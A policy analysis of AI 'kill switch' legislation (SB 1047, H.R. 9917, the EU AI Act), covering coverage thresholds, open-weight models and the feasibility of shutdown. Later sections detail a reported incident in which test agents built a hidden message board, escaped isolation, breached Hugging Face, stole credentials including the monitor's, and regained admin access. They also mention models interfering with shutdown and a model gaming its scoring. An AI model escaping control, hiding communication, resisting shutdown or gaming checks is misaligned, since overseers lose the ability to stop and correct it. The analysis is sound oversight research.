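The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of processor time for the main training of its V3 model, Prabhakar and colleagues note, and then showed with its R1 model that further training could produce strong reasoning. Even at a rental price of $10 an hour, the V3 figure comes to about $28 million, far below the $100 million threshold in both American bills. This suggests that a capable model can fall below a cost threshold, though it doesn't show that either model is dangerous.

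The dollar threshold also exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, a training run reaches both thresholds at the same point. At half that price, a developer could use 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the bill applied, and at a tenth of the price, 10²⁷.

H.R. 9917 has no operation count, so its coverage threshold would move only with the price of computing power. The bill values that power at "the prevailing market price" without fixing a date. On one reading, an unchanged model could drop out of coverage as prices fell. Officials could choose to correct this in the annual update of the definitions.

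Fine-tuning is a further problem for compute thresholds, because a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customisation will also exempt customisation that makes a safe model unsafe. The committee cited a leaked estimate, which it warned might be unreliable, that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of the estimated training data.

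Revenue is a worse guide to danger than computing power, because it measures how much customers pay. A popular but harmless product can earn $500 million, while a laboratory's most capable model earns nothing during testing. A revenue threshold is good at sparing small firms, and it gives some indication of how many people a shutdown would affect. The number of people affected is a reason to require careful shutdown procedures from large companies, but a poor reason to exempt small ones from having any.

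Other measures before Congress include the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026). It provides for licensed reviewers to assess a "very large frontier developer", and counts fine-tuning, security and evaluation as AI development spending, along with training. A threshold based on total spending could cover a company that trained many cheaper models, even if none of them reached a per-model threshold.

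BSA's proposal, the best known from the trade groups, combines a compute threshold with a capability test. It would improve on all these bills by exempting large models that proved harmless. But it would fix only half of the problem the trade groups identified, because the capability test would never apply to dangerous models below the compute threshold.

### One duty for unlike companies

The trade groups also object that a shutdown mandate imposes the same rule on companies that control different things. BSA had already distinguished between developers and deployers. In its July 2026 letter, it added integrators, which modify systems, and asked that each group have only the duties it can carry out.

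This objection was strong against the early drafts of SB 1047. BSA complained in April 2024 that developers would have to build in a full shutdown capability despite having no control over later uses. Legislators narrowed the definition, and BSA welcomed the change in June. The Assembly committee then limited the duty to copies the developer controlled and explained that the shutdown capability could be in the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of in the model itself.

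The point is stronger against H.R. 9917, which lists the same four capabilities for every covered company, including a large integrator that can't stop inference on its supplier's servers. The bill might not require the integrator to do so, since it refers to stopping inference of a technology "of such covered entity", and the integrator could argue that the underlying model belongs to someone else. CISA could resolve this by assigning each capability to the company that controls the relevant servers or accounts.

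### One kind of stop for unlike systems

A harder problem is that systems differ in what it takes to stop them safely. Perez describes four paradigms of interruption, three of them from older technologies.

An escalator is the simple case because the danger is visible, anyone may press the emergency button, and stopping usually makes people safer. Even here, engineers distinguish an ordinary stop, which slows the steps gradually, from an emergency stop, which halts them at once and can injure riders. People must also be willing to press the button. In February 2026, a man caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station lay there for more than twenty minutes while passengers went by and nobody pressed it, and he died ten days later.

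A chemical plant must be shut down in sequence, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and cutting the power may release them. Engineers plan the steps in advance, and trained operators and automatic systems carry them out. American law reflects this. When a court halts work at a dangerous workplace, the workers needed to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner" may stay. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the operator in charge of the unit gives the order.

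The difficulty in stopping a train is coordination, because a stopped train is an obstacle to the next one. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosives on the rail to warn the following driver. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to a place where passengers can get off.

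Agentic AI can present all these difficulties together. The model's developer, the deployer that runs the agent's software and the server operators each control a part, and none can stop the whole system. If the developer stops the model, the agent's software may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the deployer blocks one tool, the software may try another. Perez adds that a capable agent may recognise the stop mechanism and work around it, a difficulty with no parallel in the older cases.

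A single frontier model can belong to more than one of these paradigms at once. Stopping a recipe chatbot is a nuisance, like stopping an escalator. If the same model is running a chain of industrial orders, someone has to find the orders in progress and complete or cancel them, and a sudden halt may itself cause harm. BSA's argument about context is strongest here, but a system's use matters much more for deciding how to stop it than for deciding whether anyone should be able to.

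Perez points out that neither SB 1047 nor H.R. 9917 specifies the order in which a company should apply its shutdown measures, so trade groups that object to a one-size-fits-all mandate have found a real gap. But Perez draws the opposite conclusion and wants more law: a duty to maintain a means of stopping at every point where one is possible, an emergency public power over the infrastructure, and access to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop. The chemical industry shows how general duties can work for different systems. The law requires every operator to identify its safety systems and show that they are adequate, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

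Evidence from past incidents also suggests that different systems need different legal instruments. Perez had language models from two companies independently classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm involving AI, then analyzed 1,213 of them. In roughly 80 percent of those, nobody stopped the system. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody often had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to do so. For vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means were mostly missing. A shutdown order would address the lack of authority, and a requirement to have a shutdown capability would address the lack of technical means, so a law that imposed only one of them on every system would often leave the relevant problem unsolved. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models classified the cases, which came from a database of reported incidents.

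### Four companies under three laws

Four hypothetical companies illustrate whom each regime covers. A frontier laboratory spends $500 million training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and sells $2 billion of access to it every year. A start-up spends $200,000 adapting that model to screen job applicants and earns $5 million. A medical software firm spends $2 million training a small model to find tumours on scans and sells it to a hospital. A university spin-off spends $1 million training a specialised model on genetic sequences and sells access to biologists.

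| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Applies to training, the model and every copy the laboratory controls | Applies, including shutdown orders | No stop-button duty for the model itself, but the Commission can require its withdrawal |
| Start-up adapting the model | Does not apply; the laboratory must be able to stop the adapted copy if it controls it | Does not apply, because revenue is too low | Applies: screening job applicants is a high-risk use, so the tool needs a stop button |
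| Hospital diagnostic tool | Does not apply | Does not apply | Probably applies: the maker builds in the stop, and the hospital suspends use if it suspects danger |
| Cheap biology model | Does not apply | Does not apply unless CISA changes the definitions | No stop duty: the model is not general-purpose, and its use is not on these facts a high-risk one |

The American bills apply to the laboratory but not to the other three, which answers much of the worry about recipe apps and hospital software. A company selling a recipe app built on the laboratory's model would have no duty under either bill, but both it and the start-up would still lose their service if the laboratory shut down the model.

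The EU's stop-button requirement covers almost the opposite set of systems from the American bills. It applies to the job-screening and diagnostic tools, where mistakes harm individuals, while the frontier model is subject to the Commission's slower powers. This makes the EU a doubtful precedent for either side. Trade groups can cite it as an example of a shutdown requirement based on how a system is used, but it would impose that requirement on the start-up and the medical firm, which the American bills don't cover.

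The results change if the laboratory keeps its model for internal testing. SB 1047 would still apply, because its duty began before training. H.R. 9917 might not, because the laboratory would have no outside users and no revenue from the model. The Commission would have nothing to withdraw from the market. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, is better designed for an event like the Hugging Face attack.

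The biology model supports CalChamber's complaint that size thresholds are too narrow. SB 1047 was meant to prevent harms that included biological weapons, but its cost threshold would have excluded a cheap model that could help someone make such a weapon. H.R. 9917 would at least require CISA to consider the need to cover companies whose work could advance biological capabilities, and CISA could lower the thresholds for that reason. The trade groups' own proposals would also miss the model, which falls outside BSA's 2024 list of high-risk uses and below the high compute threshold in BSA's 2026 proposal.

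Extending a shutdown duty to this model might not achieve much in any case, because turning it off would not recover a dangerous genetic sequence it had already given someone. Screening users and restricting what the model can produce would probably do more.

### Which parts of the objection survive

The criticism of thresholds is largely correct. A fixed dollar threshold allows more computing power as prices fall, a revenue test misses new or unreleased models, and the final version of SB 1047 gave developers no way to show that a large model was harmless. These faults are reasons to amend the bills. Legislators could update the figures, count models in internal use and allow an exemption after testing, while keeping the shutdown duty.

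A duty attached to a model can be risk-based. The broader objection that it cannot assumes that a model is dangerous only when someone puts it to a particular use, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customer and no product. For systems that can act this way, capability is part of the risk, and computing power is a crude but workable way to decide which models to examine first.

One part of the objection applies to full shutdown wherever legislators set the threshold. The same model weights serve the recipe app, the job-screening tool and the dangerous user, so ending inference stops them all. Merely maintaining the ability to shut down does not affect those users, so the objection has little force against a requirement to have that ability, but a great deal against a shutdown order. The best answer in H.R. 9917 is its requirement that companies be able to suspend a single account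 or pattern of use. The bill would allow the Secretary to order that narrower step and would require any order to be proportionate, but it would not require officials to try the narrower step first.

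## Would a mandate end the release of open-weight models?

A company can suspend an account or block a pattern of use only while it runs the model itself. Once it publishes the weights, it has no way to stop the copies people have made. Opponents of SB 1047 concluded that a law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would in practice forbid them to publish the weights. They were right that developers cannot shut down other people's copies, but whether the bill required them to depends on the draft.

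### Why nobody can recall published weights

Someone who downloads a published model can run it with whatever software they like. Their requests never pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can't stop them by closing an account or ending a process. The developer can take down the original file, but existing copies remain, and other people may already have reposted it. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance wrote that users had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than a million times and had uploaded over 600 models derived from it to Hugging Face.

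The developer can't build a dependable off switch into the file either. Weights are numbers, and a separate program does the arithmetic with them. If the developer supplied a program that required a central server's approval before each session, a user could delete the check or choose a different program. The developer might train the model to stop answering when it receives a secret phrase, but somebody would have to get the phrase to a model on a stranger's computer, and the stranger could filter it out or train the behaviour away. A licence can forbid certain uses and give the developer grounds to sue, but it can't shut down a running model.

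### The "de facto ban"

Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, wrote to California's lawmakers in 2024 with the support of more than 140 technology companies. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, they argued that the kill switch could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". The bill required developers to have the shutdown capability before training began. If "full shutdown" meant stopping every copy, a developer that planned to publish its weights would already know that it would lose this capability, and could comply only by not publishing them.

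The AI Alliance gave the most careful version of this argument in May 2024. It said legislators should find out how a shutdown switch could work for open models before requiring one, and complained that the bill seemed intended to freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. It admitted that no openly available model had yet reached the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. But Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, had already passed 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and that training compute was growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer starting from 3 × 10²⁵ would reach the threshold in about ten months.

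The bill's limited duty exemption would have helped little, because under the early drafts a hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The Alliance replied that fine-tuning could introduce almost any capability.

The two chambers of commerce were less precise. CalChamber's coalition complained about the shutdown capability and liability for other people's uses in the same sentence, as though they were a single problem. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Governor Newsom that the developer requirements were "perhaps impossible to comply with" because open-source AI is so dynamic. It did not mention the shutdown duty, which legislators had already narrowed by the time it wrote on 22 August.

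### How legislators narrowed the duty

The draft of 5 June 2024 defined full shutdown as stopping a covered model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession" of the developer or a computing cluster operator. It exempted models obtained under a licence that the developer neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. An ordinary open-source licence seems to qualify, because it offers everyone the same terms. The June draft therefore probably exempted most downloaded copies already, but its double negative made this hard to see. CalChamber called the exclusions insufficient and, fairly, "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

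An amendment from the State Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which considered the bill on 18 June, settled most of the matter. In its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the committee proposed that full shutdown should cover derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer". Since an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, the requirement did not cover a model that somebody had downloaded. The committee assured the open-source community that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

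Two weeks later the bill's sponsor replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He called the claim that the bill would effectively ban open releases false. He wrote that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession, that he had always intended this, and that the recent amendment made it "crystal clear".

In its reply of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the definition's words about control applied only to derivatives. The definition also listed "a covered model" without that limit, so the firm concluded that a developer would have to be able to stop a covered model whether or not the developer controlled it. This reading was grammatically correct, but it would have made little difference in practice if every copy was a derivative. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), removed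 the ambiguity by referring to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

In May, the AI Alliance had proposed limiting developers' obligations to situations in which they have control. The August change did this for the shutdown duty, and after that the duty could not have prevented anyone from publishing weights. The AI Alliance still supported a veto in September, citing burdens on open-source development in general.

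### Liability for what other people do

The Alliance still had a reason to object, because the committee that narrowed the shutdown duty also expanded developers' other responsibilities. The June draft had exempted derivative models from most of the bill. The committee saw that a developer could copy its own model onto different hardware, call the copy a derivative and escape regulation, so it made developers answerable for derivatives as well. The final text limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled, but it did not limit the pre-release duties in the same way.

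Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer had to take reasonable care to build in safeguards to prevent the model and its derivatives from doing so, and its tests had to account for how other people might modify the model. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

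Preventing misuse is much harder for a developer that publishes weights. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, close accounts and quickly fix a weak safeguard. A company that publishes its model has to get the safeguards right before release, and they have to withstand anyone who tries to remove them with further training. The committee noticed this difficulty in its own draft, which kept the original developer responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with nearly a third of the computing power that the threshold required for initial training. The committee commented that it was "not clear that this is possible".

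Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, objected to this part of the bill. It compared an open-source model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. It added that developers could not control what users do without seriously damaging users' privacy. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, policy organisations and individuals conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. They based this prediction on liability and the precautionary principle, and did not mention the shutdown duty.

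The ransom note is a weak example, because the bill did not cover ordinary crimes. It also excluded harm that the developer's release had not caused or materially enabled, and information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It required reasonable care, whereas earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance". A developer could have published a harmless open model after testing, though with some legal uncertainty. The bill probably would have blocked, as it was meant to, the release of a model that gave real help with a biological weapon and had safeguards that were easy to remove. It might therefore have stopped some open releases near the frontier, as its opponents feared, but it would have done so even without the shutdown duty.

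### Would a mandate favour companies with closed models?

Several opponents, including the US Chamber and the AI Alliance, said the bill would strengthen companies that keep their weights private. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the August draft provided for an advisory committee to issue guidelines for open-source models only. The firm warned that courts might treat these guidelines as a standard of reasonable conduct, which would place an extra burden on open developers. It saw no matching benefit except possible tax credits, which would have needed separate legislation. The final bill reserved one of the nine seats on its Board of Frontier Models for the open-source community, which offered some influence but no protection.

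These organisations had interests of their own. The investment firm described itself as a leading investor in open-source developers, and Meta, which helped launch the Alliance, had published its own model, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Executives at closed-model companies have interests too. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by such models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

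The claim is right about the duties before release, but the shutdown duty was lighter for companies that published their weights. Under the final text, a company with a closed model had to be able to stop every copy, while a company that published its weights had to be able to stop only the copies it ran itself. Customers might also prefer a model that nobody can switch off. Ofonagoro, in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, warns that a government shutdown of a model could interrupt a business unless it has another model ready. An open-weight model on the firm's own servers would be an obvious choice, so a shutdown mandate could increase demand for open models.

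### The choice that remains

If a law exempts released copies, developers can keep publishing model weights, but the law cannot stop a dangerous copy. Covering those copies would turn the mandate into the ban that Y Combinator described, because developers cannot control a model on somebody else's computer and could comply only by not publishing it. Better drafting can make clear which option a legislature has chosen, but it cannot give developers the control they lack.

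One option is to focus on the decision to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If so, checks are most useful before release, as with SB 1047's testing duties. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The outlet also reports that the White House's new voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk does not so far cover open models, which would leave out the models that cannot be withdrawn after release.

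A developer could also stage the release, first offering the model through a hosted service, where it can still shut the model down, and publishing the weights later if nothing serious has gone wrong. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, as a hosted model before publishing its weights. AISI's analysis gives a reason to do this, although it is about the gap between different companies' models. While only closed models have a new cyber capability, defenders with access to them have time to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can use the same capability without safeguards. A hosted stage of a week or two is long enough to notice a gross malfunction but too short to repair vulnerable software around the world.

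#### Stopping copies where they run

A law can also put the duty on whoever owns the machines. Perez's proposal for an emergency public power over infrastructure would do this, and SB 1047's rule for cluster operators was a limited version of it. But that rule applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a model takes far less, so most people running a downloaded model on rented servers would never have come near the limit of 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and a common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter for each token of text. Even if K3 used all its parameters for every token, a customer would have to process about 18 trillion tokens to reach the limit, more than the leaked estimate of all the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

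A lower limit would catch more of them but require more monitoring of ordinary customers. For the largest open models, a duty on hosting companies might work fairly well for a while. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, so nearly everyone who wants to run it needs a data centre. But smaller models catch up. According to an August 2025 analysis in *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, frontier performance reaches models that fit on a consumer graphics processor within a year. The duty would then miss anyone who ran such a model at home.

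### Open weights under the AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917 does not mention open-weight models by name, and it covers only companies that offer the technology through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". A laboratory that only published weights would probably not qualify, because users would download the model rather than use it through the laboratory. A lawyer could argue that a download page is a "similar mechanism", but the laboratory would still be unlikely to meet the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year earned directly from the model. A source whom TechTarget interviewed also read the bill as aimed at those who make the technology available, and expected few companies to reach the threshold.

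The bill covers some copies that SB 1047's developer duty did not. A cloud company that earned $500 million a year by selling hosted access to an open model trained by someone else would have to be able to stop that model, because the bill's duty depends on who operates a system, not who made it.

| Where a copy of an open-weight model runs | Who must be able to stop it under SB 1047 | Who must be able to stop it under the AI Kill Switch Act |
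|---|---|---|
| The developer's own hosted service | The developer | The developer, if it earns $500 million a year from the model |
| Another company's hosted service | The cluster operator, if that company rents enough computing power to train a covered model | That company, if it earns $500 million a year from the model |
| Rented servers, for the customer's own use | The cluster operator, on the same condition | Nobody |
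| The user's own computer | Nobody | Nobody |

The U.S. House of Representatives bill could revive the argument of 2024. A company that publishes a model and also sells hosted access to it might be covered because of the hosted service. The bill would require that company to be able to "shut down such technology", and the text does not limit this to copies the company controls. CISA would probably add that limit in its rule, since the requirement would otherwise be impossible to meet, but Congress could remove the doubt by borrowing SB 1047's phrase.

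The bill also does not specify whether publishing weights should make a company more or less likely to be covered when CISA updates the definitions. Officials could exempt companies that publish weights, arguing that they cannot comply, or cover more of them, arguing that their models are harder to contain.

The events that would allow a shutdown order are also defined as if the model were closed. One example of a loss-of-control scenario is a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, which means little when anyone may download them. Lieu has openly emphasised closed models, saying in a 6 August interview that Congress should pass the bill this year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

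### How far behind are the open models?

The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so exempting them from a mandate would weaken it more than if they were years behind. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 they trailed by an average of four months on its general index of capabilities, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had put the lag at around three months.

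Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. In cyber capabilities, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October 2026, Epoch estimated the lag at six to seven months.

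The gap between the best open-weight and closed models can be very small in general rankings. The software developer Simon Willison noted that before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 55. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had 53. No earlier model planned for open release had come so close to the leading closed models, although Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models in November.

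Open models are also now good enough to do damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Such models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during an attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

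How a gap of a few months affects a shutdown mandate depends on the danger. If the danger is misuse, shutting down a closed model helps only until an open one has the same capability. The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted less than a month, which is shorter than any of these estimates, so an order of that length can still give a company time to repair a safeguard. A year-long shutdown would mostly deprive paying customers of a capability that anyone could get by then from a downloadable model.

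The exemption for published weights leaves a shutdown mandate weak against misuse, but it matters much less when the danger is a particular system that has escaped its operator's control. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, somebody had to stop them, and doing so would have been just as useful even if a comparable open model existed elsewhere. The mandate would therefore keep most of its value as an emergency brake on the systems that the largest companies run themselves.

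## Can developers build a shutdown that works, and at what cost?

Requiring a shutdown mechanism is worthwhile only if companies can build one that works. One objection is that it would cost too much. Another is that it would fail against the systems that matter most, such as agents that spread across many machines or work around the controls on them. These objections concern different kinds of switch. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can turn it off cheaply, but the same switch may not stop a group of agents that hold other people's passwords. One that could would cost much more, and nobody yet knows how to make it fully reliable.

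Andreessen Horowitz devoted a section of its August 2024 letter on SB 1047 to the burden a kill switch would place on developers. It argued that developers would have to install the switch before training, when they could not know whether the bill would cover the model, so effectively every model would need one. This argument is unconvincing because coverage depended on computing power, which a developer has to plan before training. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch as easily as regulators could. It did not estimate the engineering cost.

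In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, expected some opposition to H.R. 9917 because shutdown functionality is "costly and burdensome" to build and existing technology doesn't necessarily have it. In Bhargava's view, most of the work would fall to the developers of frontier models, since companies that build on a model can't add a shutdown to the model itself. Bhargava gave no figure either, so the burden is best judged by the work involved.

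### Stopping a hosted model, step by step

Somebody first has to notice that something is wrong. Companies already use security tools that flag unusual network traffic or odd uses of a password. In a newer method, chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads an agent's written reasoning and actions and raises an alarm if it detects a problem. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of agents' violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened. But a monitor is useful only where the company has switched it on, and it may miss an agent that behaves badly in a new way.

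The responders then have to work out which model caused the alert and where else that model is running, because an alert usually identifies only a machine or an account. Good records mostly solve this within one company, but the problem is unsolved between companies, because the victim of an attack sees commands and stolen passwords, which don't reveal whose model was involved.

Next, someone with the authority to stop the system has to decide to do it. This step requires a rule about who may give the instruction and a way to check that person's identity, but no new technology. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger asked it to. The stranger had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

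Cutting off a hosted chatbot is routine; Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. Developers can also halt training. Perez notes that Anthropic rolled back part of the training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how its work was scored.

Agents are harder to cut off, but revoking their credentials works. An ordinary program holds the passwords and carries out the model's requests, so the revocation takes effect whatever the model writes. In controlled tests, some models have interfered with their shutdown mechanisms, even when told to allow the shutdown. Perez therefore argues that a shutdown must rely on controls the agent cannot alter.

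Perez lists six places where such controls could go:

- the model itself
- the connections between the agent's program and outside tools
- the server that runs the program
- the servers that run the model
- the processors in those servers
- the power supply

The model's provider usually controls the first and fourth, while the company deploying the agent controls the second and perhaps the third. No company has shown that it can reliably coordinate a stop across all of them.

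Stopping the agent also doesn't close any accounts it has created or stop programs it has started elsewhere. The developer may have many copies of the model too, including checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. A complete shutdown requires an up-to-date list of all these accounts, programs and copies.

Finally, the company has to confirm that everything has stopped. This is easy with a chatbot, because requests fail, but an agent's program may just be waiting when the network is quiet. Cutting the power is quick, but Perez warns that it may corrupt the logs investigators need to find out what the agent did.

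### The Hugging Face attack as a test

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested all these steps. OpenAI published a detailed technical report on it in August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They were meant to work alone and without the internet, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. They found they could leave messages for one another there, and then used flaws in the service to get online.

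OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) publicized that decision. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed Artifactory, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

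Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single compromised server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, and that the company then closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. When it published this account on 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model was responsible, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight. It could remove the agents from its own systems, but it had no way to shut them down and did not know whom to ask. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network.

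OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement and nine days after the intrusion began. It made the connection after finding Hugging Face credentials in the agents' stored files, two of which Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced in response to the attack.

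#### How long the stop took

The alert that led to the shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys. The entries included credentials for the security monitoring tool, which illustrates why a stop mechanism has to be out of the agents' reach.

Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model from the one mainly responsible for the attack. They found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Switching off the model mainly responsible would not have removed the key, the code, or the script that agents had put on Hugging Face's servers, which checked for new commands every five seconds. No new commands would have arrived, but the script would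 have kept checking until somebody deleted it.

OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything using the family of models behind the attack, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, staff found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been little used. Finding this last reported copy took OpenAI ten days from the alert, even though it had complete control of its servers and strong reasons to hurry.

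### What a legal duty would have changed

*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office published in early August, used the attack to argue for mandatory standards and said the models had roamed the internet "unchecked for four days". OpenAI's later timeline shows a longer period. The agents got back online on 8 July, and the company did not begin to stop the runs until 19 July, 11 days later.

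The timeline also weakens the case for a law that requires only a simple off switch. OpenAI's staff considered stopping the run on 27 June and decided against it, so they already had the ability such a law would require.

SB 1047's written safety protocol might have done more. If OpenAI's protocol had required a stop whenever agents broke through their network isolation, the on-call staff would have had little discretion, though the company could have chosen vaguer conditions. H.R. 9917 requires companies to have a shutdown capability but not to say when they will use it, although CISA might add that requirement by rule.

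A shutdown order would have come too late, because Homeland Security could not have ordered OpenAI to act while neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew whose agents were behind the intrusion. The bill's 15-day deadline for incident reports would not have helped, since the intrusion was over in three days.

A law requiring shutdown capabilities would have helped most from 19 July onwards. In late August OpenAI was still developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task. If the law had required such tools in advance, along with an inventory of checkpoints and regular drills, responders could probably have acted within minutes and found the stray checkpoint sooner. This would have protected OpenAI's own secrets, but Hugging Face had already suffered the damage.

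An off switch can't help with an incident that nobody notices. To protect Hugging Face, OpenAI had to detect the problem and decide to act before 11 July. The company says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had not been running those monitors on these tests. Anthropic also missed incidents, according to the opinion article. When it reviewed its own tests after the attack, it found three incidents since April in which its Claude models had gained access to other companies' systems through an internet connection that an outside vendor had wrongly provided.

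OpenAI has since changed how it makes these decisions. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and it eventually aims for severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. It is also working on a system that ends a test if nobody answers the alert.

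These measures address the failures of June and July more directly than either American bill does. OpenAI adopted them without a mandate, as opponents of one can fairly point out, but only after its agents had broken into another company, and no law requires its competitors to do the same. To be useful, a law requiring shutdown capability would have to cover monitoring and the decision to stop, as well as the off switch.

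### Which piece is usually missing?

One attack may not be typical, and Perez's study of reported incidents offers a much larger sample. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez developed classification rules on 80 of them, and the two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, applied those rules to the other 1,400. Perez excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm and analysed the remaining 1,213.

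The roughly 80 percent in which nobody stopped the system come to 972 cases. An apology, a lawsuit or a withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In the other 241 cases, institutions did most of the stopping:

- companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases
- government agencies ordered a stop in 58
- courts did so in 41
- platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34
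- a technical mechanism inside the system stopped it in 32

The built-in switch that the phrase "kill switch" brings to mind was therefore the rarest kind of stop.

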